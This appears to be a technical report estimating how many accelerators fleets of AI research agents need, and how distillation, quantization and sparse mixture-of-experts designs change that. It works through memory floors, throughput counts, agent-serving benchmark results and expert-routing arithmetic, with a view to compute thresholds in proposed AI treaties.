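# How far distillation, quantization and sparse mixture-of-experts models cut the chips needed to run AI research agents

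## What a fleet of AI research agents asks of its chips

An AI research agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It writes code, launches experiments, searches papers and reads the results. The model runs on accelerators, the specialised AI chips that Nvidia and a few other companies sell, and a fleet is all the agents that share one pool of accelerators at a given time. The number of chips a fleet needs depends mostly on the model it runs. Engineers can lower that number by training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), storing the model's numbers in fewer bits (quantization), or building the model so that each piece of text passes through only a small part of it (a mixture-of-experts model).

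People drafting limits on AI development have a practical reason to want to know how many chips AI research agents need. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check for forbidden AI research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of such research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and notes that they are trivial to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft of such a treaty, would monitor every cluster with more arithmetic or memory than 16 H100 chips. But its framework is designed around training new models, and the drafters concede that controls on running existing ones would need more invasive measures. A fleet of agents only has to run a model. It would fall below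 the treaty's limit if a dozen chips were enough for useful research, but not if the work took thousands.

### The agent loop

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the plain terms of *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a model takes one sequence of tokens as input, the context, and produces another sequence as output. An agent is a program wrapped around that function, and it works like this:

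1. The program sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the task.
2. The model generates tokens. Usually these are some intermediate reasoning, a short message and a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The program runs the tool. The model has no part in this step.
4. The program appends the model's output and the tool's result to the context and calls the model again.

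The run ends when the model responds without a tool call. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write each step as $H_{i+1} = H_i \,\|\, \text{output}_i \,\|\, \text{result}_i$, where $H_i$ is the context before call $i$ and $\|$ joins text end to end.

The context grows with every call, and each call sends all of it again. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) gives an example with 200 tokens of instructions and 150 new tokens per turn. The fifth prompt is about 950 tokens long, of which about 150 are new. A server that processed every prompt from scratch would process 3,250 tokens over the five calls instead of 950. Total input grows with the square of the number of turns. According to *TripleKV* (2026), agent prompts can reach 100,000 tokens and a single task can take 100 model calls, each adding only 1,000 to 2,500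 new tokens. At 1,000 new tokens per call, 100 calls would mean processing about 5 million input tokens, compared with 100,000 if the server processed each token only once.

Serving software avoids this by keeping the intermediate results that the model computed for every earlier token. This store, the context memory (engineers call it the KV cache), strongly affects how many agents fit on a chip.

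Yuan and colleagues measured this reuse by running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two open models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, served from a pair of H100s. They used five benchmarks that range from data analysis to software engineering, and most configurations averaged 12 to 62 turns per task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, contexts averaged 69,000 to 80,000 tokens. The server reused 84.6–99.5% of input tokens, and generating new tokens took 91.0–98.6% of the model's running time. An estimate can therefore start from the chip time needed to generate tokens and treat input as a correction.

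There are two reasons for caution. None of the five benchmarks tests research itself, and research runs may well be longer. *DualPath* (2026) describes typical agent runs as having dozens or hundreds of turns, with contexts of up to a million tokens. The high reuse rates also depend on keeping the context memory in fast storage. Yuan and colleagues warn that many agents with long contexts can together exceed the chips' memory, and the server then has to move the context memory elsewhere or recompute it.

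The number of turns also varies with the model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Switching off reasoning mode avoids generating reasoning tokens, but one of the two models then averaged 108.8 turns on the data-analytics benchmark, about six times the 18.0 it averaged with reasoning on. Much of the difference came from the model retrying file edits that kept failing.

### What one generated token costs

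A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. **Total parameters** are all the weights, which the chips must store. **Active parameters** are those used to compute a given token. In an ordinary "dense" model, the two counts are the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers hold a collection of sub-networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the active count can be a small fraction of the total. Precision is the number of bits per weight. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits.

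Each generated token uses a chip in three ways. It needs the weights to be in memory at all. It needs the chip to move them from memory to the arithmetic units, which uses memory bandwidth. And it needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, puts the last two together for the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short contexts:

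$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{p \cdot N}{B},\ \frac{2 \cdot N \cdot b}{C}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes per weight, $B$ the memory bandwidth, $C$ the operations per second and $b$ the **batch size**, the number of requests the chip processes together in one pass. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so a pass takes as long as the slower of the two.

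Take a dense model of 70 billion parameters at 8 bits on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory, 3.3 TB/s of bandwidth and about $2 \cdot 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second. Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.07 milliseconds. A chip that serves a single request at a time thus spends nearly all its time moving weights around. But one read serves the whole batch, so further requests cost no extra time until the arithmetic also fills 21 milliseconds, which happens at a batch of about 300. Every request then gets about 47 tokens a second. Beyond that point a bigger batch only slows everyone down. (These are specification-sheet numbers. Erdil assumes that real systems sustain about 70% of the arithmetic and 75% of the bandwidth.)

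The 47 tokens a second is the **speed per agent**, the rate at which one agent receives output. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* measures it for each request, starting at the first output token.

This result does not hold for long contexts. Each token in an agent's context takes up a fixed amount of **context memory**, equal to layers × key and value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. A hypothetical model with 80 layers, 16 such heads and 128 two-byte numbers per head needs about a third of a megabyte per token, so an agent with 70,000 tokens of context would need 23 GB. The 70-billion-parameter model above leaves 10 GB free on an H100, so if it had these dimensions, the chip would not have room for even one such agent.

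Besides storing an agent's context memory, the chip has to read it again for each token it generates, and agents with different contexts can't share that read. Ten of these agents would need 229 GB of context reads per step, compared with 70 GB for the weights. Long contexts also add arithmetic. By Erdil's formula, if the model has 64 query heads, looking back over 70,000 tokens adds about 180 billion operations per generated token, on top of the 140 billion for the weights. Two operations per active parameter is therefore a fair estimate for short contexts but too low for long ones. Some designs do more arithmetic in the attention step to shrink the context memory. DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model, stores 512 numbers per layer for each token, compared with 2,048 in the made-up model.

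For a mixture-of-experts model, the arithmetic on the weights scales with active parameters, but the memory reads don't when requests are batched. If each token uses one expert in 16, a chip serving a single request reads a sixteenth of the expert weights per token. In a batch of 64 requests, different tokens go to different experts, and if the routing is random and independent (Erdil's simplifying assumption), the chip reads about 98% of the expert weights. At scale, it reads nearly the whole model on every pass, and the requests in the batch share those reads.

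Comparing chips requires a common unit, and the usual one is the **H100-equivalent**. The draft agreement defines it as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the rate of one H100. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil built the model above, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. Both definitions count arithmetic and ignore memory. That can mislead: Nvidia's H200 has the same dense arithmetic rate as the H100, so it is one H100-equivalent, yet by NVIDIA's own figures it holds 141 GB and reads 4.8 TB/s. (The same specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations, which is double the dense rate. Anyone who copies that number into an estimate will be off by a factor of two.)

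### The memory floor and the throughput count

Every estimate of a fleet's chips comes down to two numbers. The **memory floor** is the fewest accelerators that can hold one working copy of the model:

$$\text{memory floor} = \frac{\text{total parameters} \times \text{bytes per weight} + \text{working memory}}{\text{memory per accelerator}}$$

rounded up to a whole chip. Working memory covers the serving software's buffers and the context memory of at least a few agents. The **throughput count** is the number of chips that can generate tokens fast enough for everyone:

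$$\text{throughput count} = \frac{\text{number of agents}}{\text{agents per accelerator}}$$

The fleet needs the larger of the two.

The awkward term is agents per accelerator, the number of agents that one chip serves at once at a stated speed per agent. It has to be measured on a loaded system, as with the replayed coding sessions in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). An agent generates no tokens while a tool runs, so one chip can serve more agents than its batch holds. On GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that tools took up to 28.7% of the time. But the agent's context still takes up memory during the wait. The system in *TripleKV* predicts how long a tool will take and fetches the context back to the server's ordinary memory before the next call.

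As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has 1 trillion total parameters at 8 bits, which take up 1,000 GB, and needs another 120 GB of working memory. On H100s with 80 GB each, the memory floor is 1,120 / 80 = 14 chips. Suppose also that each chip serves 10 agents when the system is loaded.

- **A fleet of 10 agents** has a throughput count of 1, but no single chip can hold the model. It needs 14 chips, or 1.4 per agent.
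- **A fleet of 10,000 agents** has a throughput count of 1,000, and the floor is irrelevant. It needs 0.1 chips per agent.

The two counts cross at 140 agents. Below that, adding agents costs no extra chips, and a smaller fleet saves none.

This is why it matters which count a technique lowers. Suppose an engineer halves the active parameters of the made-up model and leaves the total alone. The fleet of 10,000 might then manage with as few as 500 chips, while the fleet of 10 still needs 14. Storing the weights in 4 bits brings the floor down to 620 GB, or 8 chips. That is short of half, because the working memory hasn't shrunk. A student model (the small model that distillation produces) with 250 billion parameters at 8 bits would need 370 GB with the same working memory, or 5 chips. The formulas predict this general pattern:

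| Technique | What it changes | Memory floor | Throughput count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | Fewer active parameters per token | Stays the same | Falls, as arithmetic per token falls |
| Fewer bits per weight | Fewer bytes to store and read | Falls, at most by the ratio of bits | Falls, at most by the ratio of bits |
| Smaller student | Fewer total parameters | Falls, roughly with the total | Falls only if the student also has fewer active parameters |

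The first row compares a sparse model with a dense one of the same total size. A sparse model has a higher floor than a dense model with the same number of *active* parameters, because its idle experts still take up memory. The table's figures are predictions from simple formulas, and they are less reliable for long contexts. Neither sparse experts nor fewer bits per weight shrink context memory, which engineers have to compress separately. The table also doesn't cover whether a model that needs fewer chips does research as well as one that needs more.

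### Chips for the experiments

The two counts cover only the chips that run the agents. The experiments that agents launch to train and test models also need accelerators. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* similarly divides large developers' chip use into research, training and inference (running finished models).

A small fleet's experiments can easily need more chips than the agents themselves. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers produced around half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents. If each of the 10 agents in the example ran one experiment of that size at the same time, the experiments would take up to 80 chips, against 14 for the agents. Checking that an idea still works at large scale takes far more, and some of the most consequential innovations only show their full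 benefit at that scale. A fleet could cut its experiment chips by sharing them and running fewer experiments, but this would slow the research. It is unclear by how much, because, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established how far computing power, as opposed to ideas and labour, limits frontier AI research.

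## Measuring how many agents one accelerator can serve

Two public benchmarks now measure something close to agents per accelerator. Each replays recorded coding-agent sessions against a working server, increases the number running at once, and records how fast each session receives its tokens. The two sets of sessions are quite different, so the results aren't interchangeable.

### Two ways to replay an agent

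AA-AgentPerf, which Artificial Analysis launched in June 2026, replays sessions in which open models worked through real issues in public code repositories. Hardware vendors get 500 sample sessions to tune their systems on, containing 18,997 prompts, or about 38 model calls per session. The longest sessions in the benchmark run to 200 turns. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. The median output is about 150 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* page. The test program simulates each tool call by pausing for as long as a real call of that kind took, which is about one second at the median and at most five.

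At launch, each test had a speed target, such as 20 tokens a second per agent with the first token inside 10 seconds. The benchmark doubled the number of agents until the system missed the target, then searched between the last two numbers it had tried for the largest that passed. To pass, a system had to reach the target speed on at least 75% of requests and deliver the first token on time for at least 95%. Operators may use the same optimizations as commercial services, including reusing context memory, running prompt reading and token generation on separate chips, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large model to check in one pass. Artificial Analysis also checks accuracy so that operators can't gain capacity by degrading the output.

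The research firm SemiAnalysis released the other benchmark in August 2026. The firm recorded its own staff's traffic to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and collected over 8,000 sessions and 610 billion tokens (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). The benchmark's first version replays 393 of those sessions. The median input is 142,000 tokens, about five times the AA-AgentPerf average. The median output is 444 tokens, and the median pause between calls is 3.84 seconds. In about 44% of sessions the main agent launches subagents, which are short-lived helpers with their own fresh contexts, so requests arrive in bursts.

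SemiAnalysis replaced all of the staff's text in the replay with coded blocks that preserve the lengths and the overlaps between prompts, and the test program fills the blocks with synthetic code. Speculative decoding would behave oddly on such text, so the benchmark fixes the share of drafted tokens that the model accepts, using rates from real coding tasks. AgentX has no speed target. It runs each system at many loads and plots throughput against speed, so a reader who wants a count of agents has to choose a point on the curve.

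### The reference model

Both benchmarks use DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model, which is also the reference model for the worked examples below. According to its developers' technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them for each token.

The design details in the same report make it possible to check those counts. The model has 61 layers, each with 384 experts that the router can choose from, plus one shared expert that every token uses. An expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers:

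$$3 \times 7{,}168 \times 3{,}072 \approx 66 \text{ million weights per expert}$$

$$66 \text{ million} \times 384 \times 61 \approx 1.55 \text{ trillion weights in routed experts}$$

That is nearly all of the total. The router picks six experts per layer, and each token also passes through the shared expert, so a token uses seven experts per layer, or about 28 billion weights over the 61 layers. The attention layers and smaller parts would make up the other 21 billion active parameters. The sparsity ratio, total parameters divided by active ones, is about 33.

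DeepSeek trained the expert weights to work in 4 bits and serves them in that form, so the weights take up roughly 800 GB instead of the 3,200 GB that 16-bit storage would need. Six H200s could hold them, or three of the newer GB300 GPUs with 288 GB each, not counting working memory.

### A baseline for 1,000 agents

The launch results of AA-AgentPerf covered this model on several systems. NVIDIA published figures at 30 tokens a second per agent for two of them, the GB300 NVL72 (a rack of 72 GPUs on a single fast network) and the H200 (from the previous generation of chips). The rows for 1,000 agents are calculated from these figures by division.

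| | GB300 NVL72 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per GPU | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| GPUs for 1,000 agents | 18 | 715 |
| Agents per megawatt | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| GPU power for 1,000 agents | 16 kW | 385 kW |
| Who configured the system | Nvidia | Artificial Analysis |

Both GPU counts are far above the three or six needed to hold the weights, so at this size throughput determines how many GPUs are needed. An agent generating 30 tokens a second without pause would produce about 2.6 million tokens a day, and 1,000 such agents would produce about 2.6 billion. The power row includes only the GPUs and their memory. Artificial Analysis leaves out processors, networking and cooling.

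The 18 GPUs are a quarter of a rack that could serve about 4,100 agents, and a cluster of exactly 18 might not reach the same rate per GPU. Tuned setups for this model tend to be larger. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, one competitive GB300 setup uses 40 GPUs, in three groups of eight and one group of 16. The H200 count is also approximate because 1.4 is rounded. The actual value could be anywhere from 1.35 to 1.45, which would require between 690 and 741 H200s.

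### Where a 41-fold gap comes from

The GB300 served about 41 times as many agents per GPU as the H200. Both systems ran the same model, so sparse experts and distillation can't account for any of the difference, which comes from the chips, the network between them and the serving software.

The chips explain only a small part of NVIDIA's result. A GB300 GPU has about twice the memory of an H200. The B200, a chip of the same generation as the GB300, reads its memory about 1.7 times as fast as the H200. Newer chips may also gain from 4-bit arithmetic, the only overlap between the hardware gap and quantization. NVIDIA lists 4-bit and 8-bit routines among the reasons for its result.

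The network matters because of how a mixture-of-experts model spreads over GPUs. Suppose eight GPUs share the 800 GB of weights. With large batches, each GPU reads nearly its whole 100 GB on every pass. At the B200's 8 TB/s this takes 12.5 milliseconds, which limits the system to 80 passes a second. If 32 GPUs share the same weights, each reads 25 GB, which takes about 3 milliseconds. Four times as many GPUs also send their agents' tokens to each expert, so each read of an expert's weights serves a batch four times as large.

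Splitting a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs adds traffic, because at every layer each token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. An ordinary server has fast links among eight GPUs and a slower network beyond them, while the NVL72 rack has fast links among all 72. On DeepSeek R1, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 rack had up to 4.4 times the throughput per GPU of an eight-GPU B200 server with GPUs of the same generation. More memory also helped. The GB300 rack, with 50% more memory per GPU, reached up to 2.83 times the throughput of the GB200 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both numbers are best cases from different models and request lengths, so multiplying them would not be meaningful.

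Adding memory to the chips increases the room for agents' contexts by a larger percentage than it increases total memory, because the weights take the same amount of memory either way. After 800 GB of weights, eight B200s at 192 GB each have about 740 GB left, and eight B300s at 288 GB have about 1,500 GB. So 50% more memory doubles the room for contexts. Measurements by Quilici and colleagues agree with this arithmetic, with eight B300s keeping about 43 million tokens of context in the chips' memory, against 22 million for eight B200s. With 384 sessions on the B300s, 91% of input tokens were already in that memory. With 196 sessions on the B200s, only 73% were, and the server fetched nearly 20% from its slower ordinary memory.

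By the same arithmetic, memory capacity probably didn't limit the H200 in this test. If eight H200s stored the experts in 4 bits, they would have about 330 GB left, enough for some 10 million tokens, or about 360 agents with AA-AgentPerf's average input. At 1.4 agents per GPU, they served only about 11. The estimate is rough, and a lack of memory does limit the H200 in AgentX, where the sessions are much longer. Here, slow prompt reading or poorly tuned software is a more likely cause.

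Software differences may have affected the comparison between the GB300 and the H200. NVIDIA submitted the GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200 one and warned that it may be able to perform better. Serving setups for this model were improving almost daily at the time.

Quilici and colleagues report how much single software changes can be worth:

- SGLang, an open-source serving program, used to prepare new GPU code for nearly every context length it met. Passing the length in as an ordinary number raised output by about 27% at 384 concurrent sessions.
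- Another SGLang setting forces the server to generate tokens between bouts of prompt reading. It raised output on DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141%, but the median wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.
- A fix to ATOM, the chipmaker AMD's own serving program, raised the share of input that it could reuse from 5.6% to 96.45% on one set of sessions.

Software alone also changed how the chips ranked. AMD's MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar under vLLM, another open-source serving program, until August 21, when new vLLM code put the B200 ahead.

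A benchmark that counts only tokens can rate a server as fast even when its answers are wrong. In one SGLang setup, for example, the server loaded reused context into the wrong places and found the right passage in only 2 of 128 tests on a 127,500-token prompt. After the repair, it found the passage in all 128.

The figures 57.5 and 1.4 therefore describe two particular deployments. A skilled team with H200s would likely get well past 1.4, though nobody has published by how much, and a team with GB300s but without Nvidia's engineers could fall short of 57.5. An estimate based only on a cluster's chips should be a range that allows for both possibilities.

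### The speed has to come with the count

NVIDIA and Artificial Analysis give different target speeds. Artificial Analysis listed 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA's technical post lists 30, 100 and 300 and labels its agent counts as results at 30. A second NVIDIA launch post mentions targets of 20 and 60, so the 57.5 agents may have received only 20 tokens a second.

In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the throughput per GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The number of users a GPU can serve is its throughput divided by the speed per user, so it fell about 300-fold while the speed rose about 10-fold.

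If the 57.5 agents did run at 20 tokens a second, raising them to 30 would cut the number each GPU can serve by at least a third, because a GPU's total throughput doesn't rise when each user gets more speed. The 1,000 agents would then need at least 27 GPUs, or about 47 on the average slope of the SemiAnalysis curve, though the curve is probably flatter at the slow end. The worked examples here use NVIDIA's stated 30 tokens a second, but that figure is uncertain.

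Someone running research agents unattended could also let each one run slowly. Quilici and colleagues note that batch processing and very long-running agents can use the highest-throughput settings, where replies start late. More agents would fit on each chip, but every task would take longer. A fleet of 1,000 slow agents does less research in a given time than 1,000 fast ones, so the number of agents alone doesn't measure the size of a research effort.

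### When throughput replaces agents

At launch, the headline metric of AA-AgentPerf was the number of agents per megawatt. Artificial Analysis now treats total server throughput, plotted against output speed, as the primary result. This throughput includes input tokens, even those the server only fetched from context memory. A case study by the vLLM serving program's developers (vLLM, 2026) likewise plots total tokens per dollar.

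Dividing a server's total throughput, with input tokens included, by the output speed per agent greatly overstates how many agents it can serve. Suppose an agent sends 27,000 tokens and receives 300 back over 10 seconds. It receives 30 tokens a second but adds 2,730 tokens a second to the server's total. Dividing that total by 30 would count 91 agents for each real one. A safe conversion needs the number of sessions that ran during the test, or the full input and output lengths along with the time per turn.

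### Coding sessions in place of research

Neither benchmark replays AI research. AgentX comes somewhat closer, since SemiAnalysis staff use agents for analyst research and spreadsheets as well as code. Research agents would probably differ from coding agents in two ways, one raising the number of agents an accelerator can serve and the other lowering it.

Longer contexts lower the number of agents one accelerator can serve. When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 models on AgentX, the median input was 88,000 tokens and one request in ten exceeded 272,000. AA-AgentPerf stops at about 131,000. Contexts take less memory on the reference model than on most because its attention design compresses them. At a million tokens, it needs 10% of the context memory of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. A fleet running a model without that design would lose more agents per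 chip as its contexts grew.

An accelerator can serve more agents when they wait longer for their tools. A coding agent's tools mostly return within seconds, but a research agent may start a training run and wait an hour. If it generates tokens for five minutes and then waits for 60, it needs the chip for one minute in 13. A server that moved its context elsewhere during the wait could in principle take on 13 times as many such agents. Fetching a context back is fairly quick. In AMD's ATOM, reloading 32,000 tokens from ordinary memory took about 0.32 seconds, against roughly 2.5 seconds to recompute them. Neither AgentX nor AA-AgentPerf can measure the effect of hour-long waits, because AgentX caps idle time at five minutes and AA-AgentPerf caps each tool delay at five seconds.

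Nobody has published enough recordings of research agents to show which effect is larger. The baseline of 18 GPUs per 1,000 agents therefore applies to agents that behave like coders and are nearly always busy. Agents that spend most of their time waiting on experiments would need fewer GPUs.

### Smaller models and newer chips

Later results show that the rack's advantage depends on model size. On Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion total parameters, NVIDIA reports about 80 times the throughput per megawatt on the GB300 rack as on an eight-GPU H200 server, compared with up to 15 times on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single B200 server. Some of the 80-fold gap exists because, as Quilici and colleagues point out, the vLLM and NVIDIA engineers have not concentrated on tuning Kimi K3 for the H200's generation.

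For MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, ordinary B200 and B300 servers instead beat the racks on throughput per dollar, and the best setup ran the model on just two B300s. Smaller models don't need to be spread across as many chips, so they gain less from the rack's network, which the operator still pays for. The result is again partly due to software, because nobody had yet written well-tuned code to spread this model widely. A model of this size is much easier to run agents with on a few ordinary servers than one with trillions of parameters.

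These results are reported as throughput per dollar or per megawatt, and they don't translate directly into agents per GPU. AA-AgentPerf has also moved to smaller models. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists a setup for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that uses eight GPUs of a Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack, four to read prompts and four to generate tokens.

NVIDIA claims that rack delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 160 tokens a second per user. NVIDIA made the measurement itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. The speed is also far above the baseline's 30 tokens a second, and ratios at high speeds tend to favor the newer system because the older one is nearer its limit. Dividing the 18 GPUs by 30 would therefore not give a sound estimate.

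### Savings the baseline already contains

The figure of 57.5 agents per GPU already includes savings from sparsity and quantization, so applying all three techniques to it would count those savings twice. The reference model activates only one weight in 33 and stores its expert weights, about 97% of the total, in 4 bits each. For example, cutting the 18 GPUs to five because 4-bit weights need a quarter of the memory would count a saving that DeepSeek had made before the benchmark. The measured figures also include gains from compressed contexts and, depending on the configuration, speculative decoding.

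DeepSeek used distillation to merge skills, not to reduce model size. It trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them all. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters to store, so a smaller student model could still lower the baseline. Sparsity and low precision can lower it further only if a design activates fewer than one weight in 33 or uses fewer than 4 bits.

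## Sparse mixture-of-experts models: chips saved and quality lost

DeepSeek V4 Pro activates one weight in 33 for each token, but this does not cut the number of chips it needs by a factor of 33. The number of chips saved by using sparse experts depends on how many agents share a copy of the model and on the quality of the dense model it replaces.

### One token's path through the model

The reference model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and updates that list 61 times, once per layer. Each layer works in the same order:

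1. **Attention** combines the token with the context before it. Every token uses the same attention weights.
2. **The router** multiplies the token's list by a small matrix with one row per expert, which gives each of the 384 experts a score.
3. **The experts** with the six highest scores process the token, along with the shared expert that every token uses.
4. The layer adds up the experts' outputs, weights the routed ones by their scores, and passes the updated list to the next layer.

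A token therefore passes through 366 of the 23,424 routed experts. The first several layers are an exception to step 2. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, they have no learned scores, and a fixed function of the token's ID determines its experts, so the same fragment of text always goes to the same experts in those layers.

Training has to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, because the rest would then learn little. DeepSeek's method gives each expert a bias, a number added to its score when the router chooses. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, use a version of this method at Amazon and slightly raise the bias of underused experts after every training step. Balance also matters when the model is running, because the other chips have to wait for the chip that holds the most-used experts.

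### Less arithmetic, but nearly as many memory reads

Erdil counts the weights that take part in the arithmetic for one token as

$$N_{\text{active}} = N_{\text{attention}} + \frac{N_{\text{experts}}}{s} + N_{\text{output}}$$

where $s$, the **sparsity factor**, is the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses, and $N_{\text{output}}$ is the final layer that turns the result into a choice of token. At two operations per active weight, the reference model needs about 98 billion operations per token, and a dense model of the same total size would need 3.2 trillion. For the routed experts, $s$ is 384 / 6 = 64. The ratio for the whole model is only 33, because attention and the other parts that work on every token don't get any cheaper when a designer adds experts.

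Batching erodes the saving in memory reads, because a chip can leave an expert unread only if no token in the batch uses it. If tokens choose experts independently and evenly, as Erdil assumes, one token skips a given expert with probability $1 - 1/s$, and all $b$ tokens in a batch skip it with probability $(1 - 1/s)^b$. The share of expert weights that the chips read on each pass is therefore

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^b$$

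With one expert in 32 active, this gives:

| Agents in the batch ($b$) | Share of expert weights read per pass | Reading per agent, as a share of all expert weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.1% |
| 32 | 64% | 2.0% |
| 128 | 98% | 0.8% |

A single agent gets the full 32-fold saving in reads, which makes it faster but doesn't free any chips, because they must still hold the whole model. With 128 agents, the chips read nearly the whole model, so each agent's share of the reading is about the same as for a dense model of the same total size. The model does 32 times less arithmetic at every batch size, but this only helps once the chips spend most of their time on arithmetic.

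That takes a very large batch. The dense 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed about 300 requests at once on an H100 before its arithmetic took as long as its reads. At 4 bits the reads take half as long, so about 150 requests would be enough. The reference model reads 33 weights for every one a given token uses, so it needs about 33 times as many requests, or about 5,000.

H100s run out of memory long before that. Sixteen of them have 480 GB left after the weights, enough for roughly 500 agents with contexts of 27,000 tokens, the AA-AgentPerf average. Each pass would then take about 15 milliseconds to read the weights and 1.5 milliseconds to do the arithmetic on them. These times leave out the work on the contexts. The eight H200s in AA-AgentPerf served only about 11 agents, so real servers can be much further from the limit. A cluster's H100-equivalents are therefore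 a poor guide to how fast it can generate tokens with such a sparse model.

Keeping the arithmetic units busy is easier with prompts, because the server processes many new tokens of a prompt together and each counts towards $b$. A few agents sending tool results of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens are enough, so the sparse model gets much more of its saving on prompts.

Real routing is also less even than the formula assumes. The chipmaker Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) reports that about 19 of the 256 experts in each layer handled half of the routing traffic. If each token in such a model uses eight experts, half of them from the popular 19, a batch of 32 tokens would read about 46% of the experts, compared with 64% under even routing. A batch of 128 would read about 90% instead of 98%. Uneven routing therefore helps small fleets a little and makes hardly any difference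 to large ones.

### Ten H100s before the first agent

Sparsity does not reduce the minimum memory a model needs. The reference model's roughly 800 GB of weights would fill ten H100s, leaving no room for context memory. An eleventh chip would add room for about 90 agents with average contexts, ignoring the serving software's buffers. H100 servers usually have eight chips, so the smallest convenient setup is two servers, or 16 chips.

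### Spreading the experts over a rack

Larger fleets can spread the experts over more chips, so each chip does fewer reads and each expert receives more tokens, as in the earlier comparison of eight GPUs with 32. If each GPU serves 50 agents, an average expert receives about six tokens per pass in a group of eight GPUs and about 56 in a group of 72.

Chips multiply large blocks of numbers much more efficiently than small ones, and each expert receives only small blocks. Sarkar and colleagues found that, in training on Nvidia B200s, a performance estimate that treats the experts' many small multiplications as a single large one can overstate chip utilization by up to a factor of ten. They didn't measure serving, but the experts receive small blocks there as well.

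The drawback of spreading experts across chips is the traffic between them. If each of a token's 7,168 numbers takes two bytes, sending them to six experts and getting six results back moves about 172 kB per layer, or 10.5 MB over 61 layers. With 50 tokens per chip in each pass, each chip receives about 525 MB. Erdil gives the one-way speed between H100s as 450 GB/s within a server and 50 GB/s per chip between servers, so the traffic takes 1.2 milliseconds within a server and 10.5 between servers. Reading the reference model's weights takes about 7.6 milliseconds if 32 H100s share them, so the traffic between servers would take longer than the reads. A rack with fast links among all its chips avoids this.

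DeepSeek-V3 limited how many servers the experts for one token could sit on. The V4 models drop that limit, so the experts can be spread across more servers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a redesign of how the work is split across chips to keep training efficient without the limit.

### The saving against an equally good dense model

The ratio of 33 comes from comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with a dense model of 1.6 trillion weights, which would probably be better. A dense model of 49 billion weights would need the same amount of arithmetic as V4 Pro and would be worse. The right comparison is with an equally good dense model, whose size would be somewhere between those two.

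Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measure the saving as **efficiency leverage**, the computing needed to train a dense model to a given loss divided by the computing needed to train a sparse model to the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If both models train on the same amount of data, efficiency leverage equals the ratio of their operations per token, which is what matters for running agents.

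The group trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters, fitted a formula to the results, and then tested it on a pair of larger runs. Both models in the pair saw the same trillion tokens of text:

| | Ling-mini-beta (sparse) | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Active parameters | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Average benchmark score | 45.5 | 44.0 |

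The sparse model has a sparsity ratio of about 21, but it cut arithmetic only by a factor of 7, and it has 2.9 times as many weights to store. Tian and colleagues cite an older example, DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters and performs about as well as a dense model of 7 billion. Its sparsity ratio is 5.7, but it uses 2.5 times less arithmetic than the dense model and has 2.3 times as many weights. In both cases the reduction in arithmetic was between a third and a half of the sparsity ratio.

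Their formula can be written as

$$\text{efficiency leverage} \approx (A + 0.016)^{-x}$$

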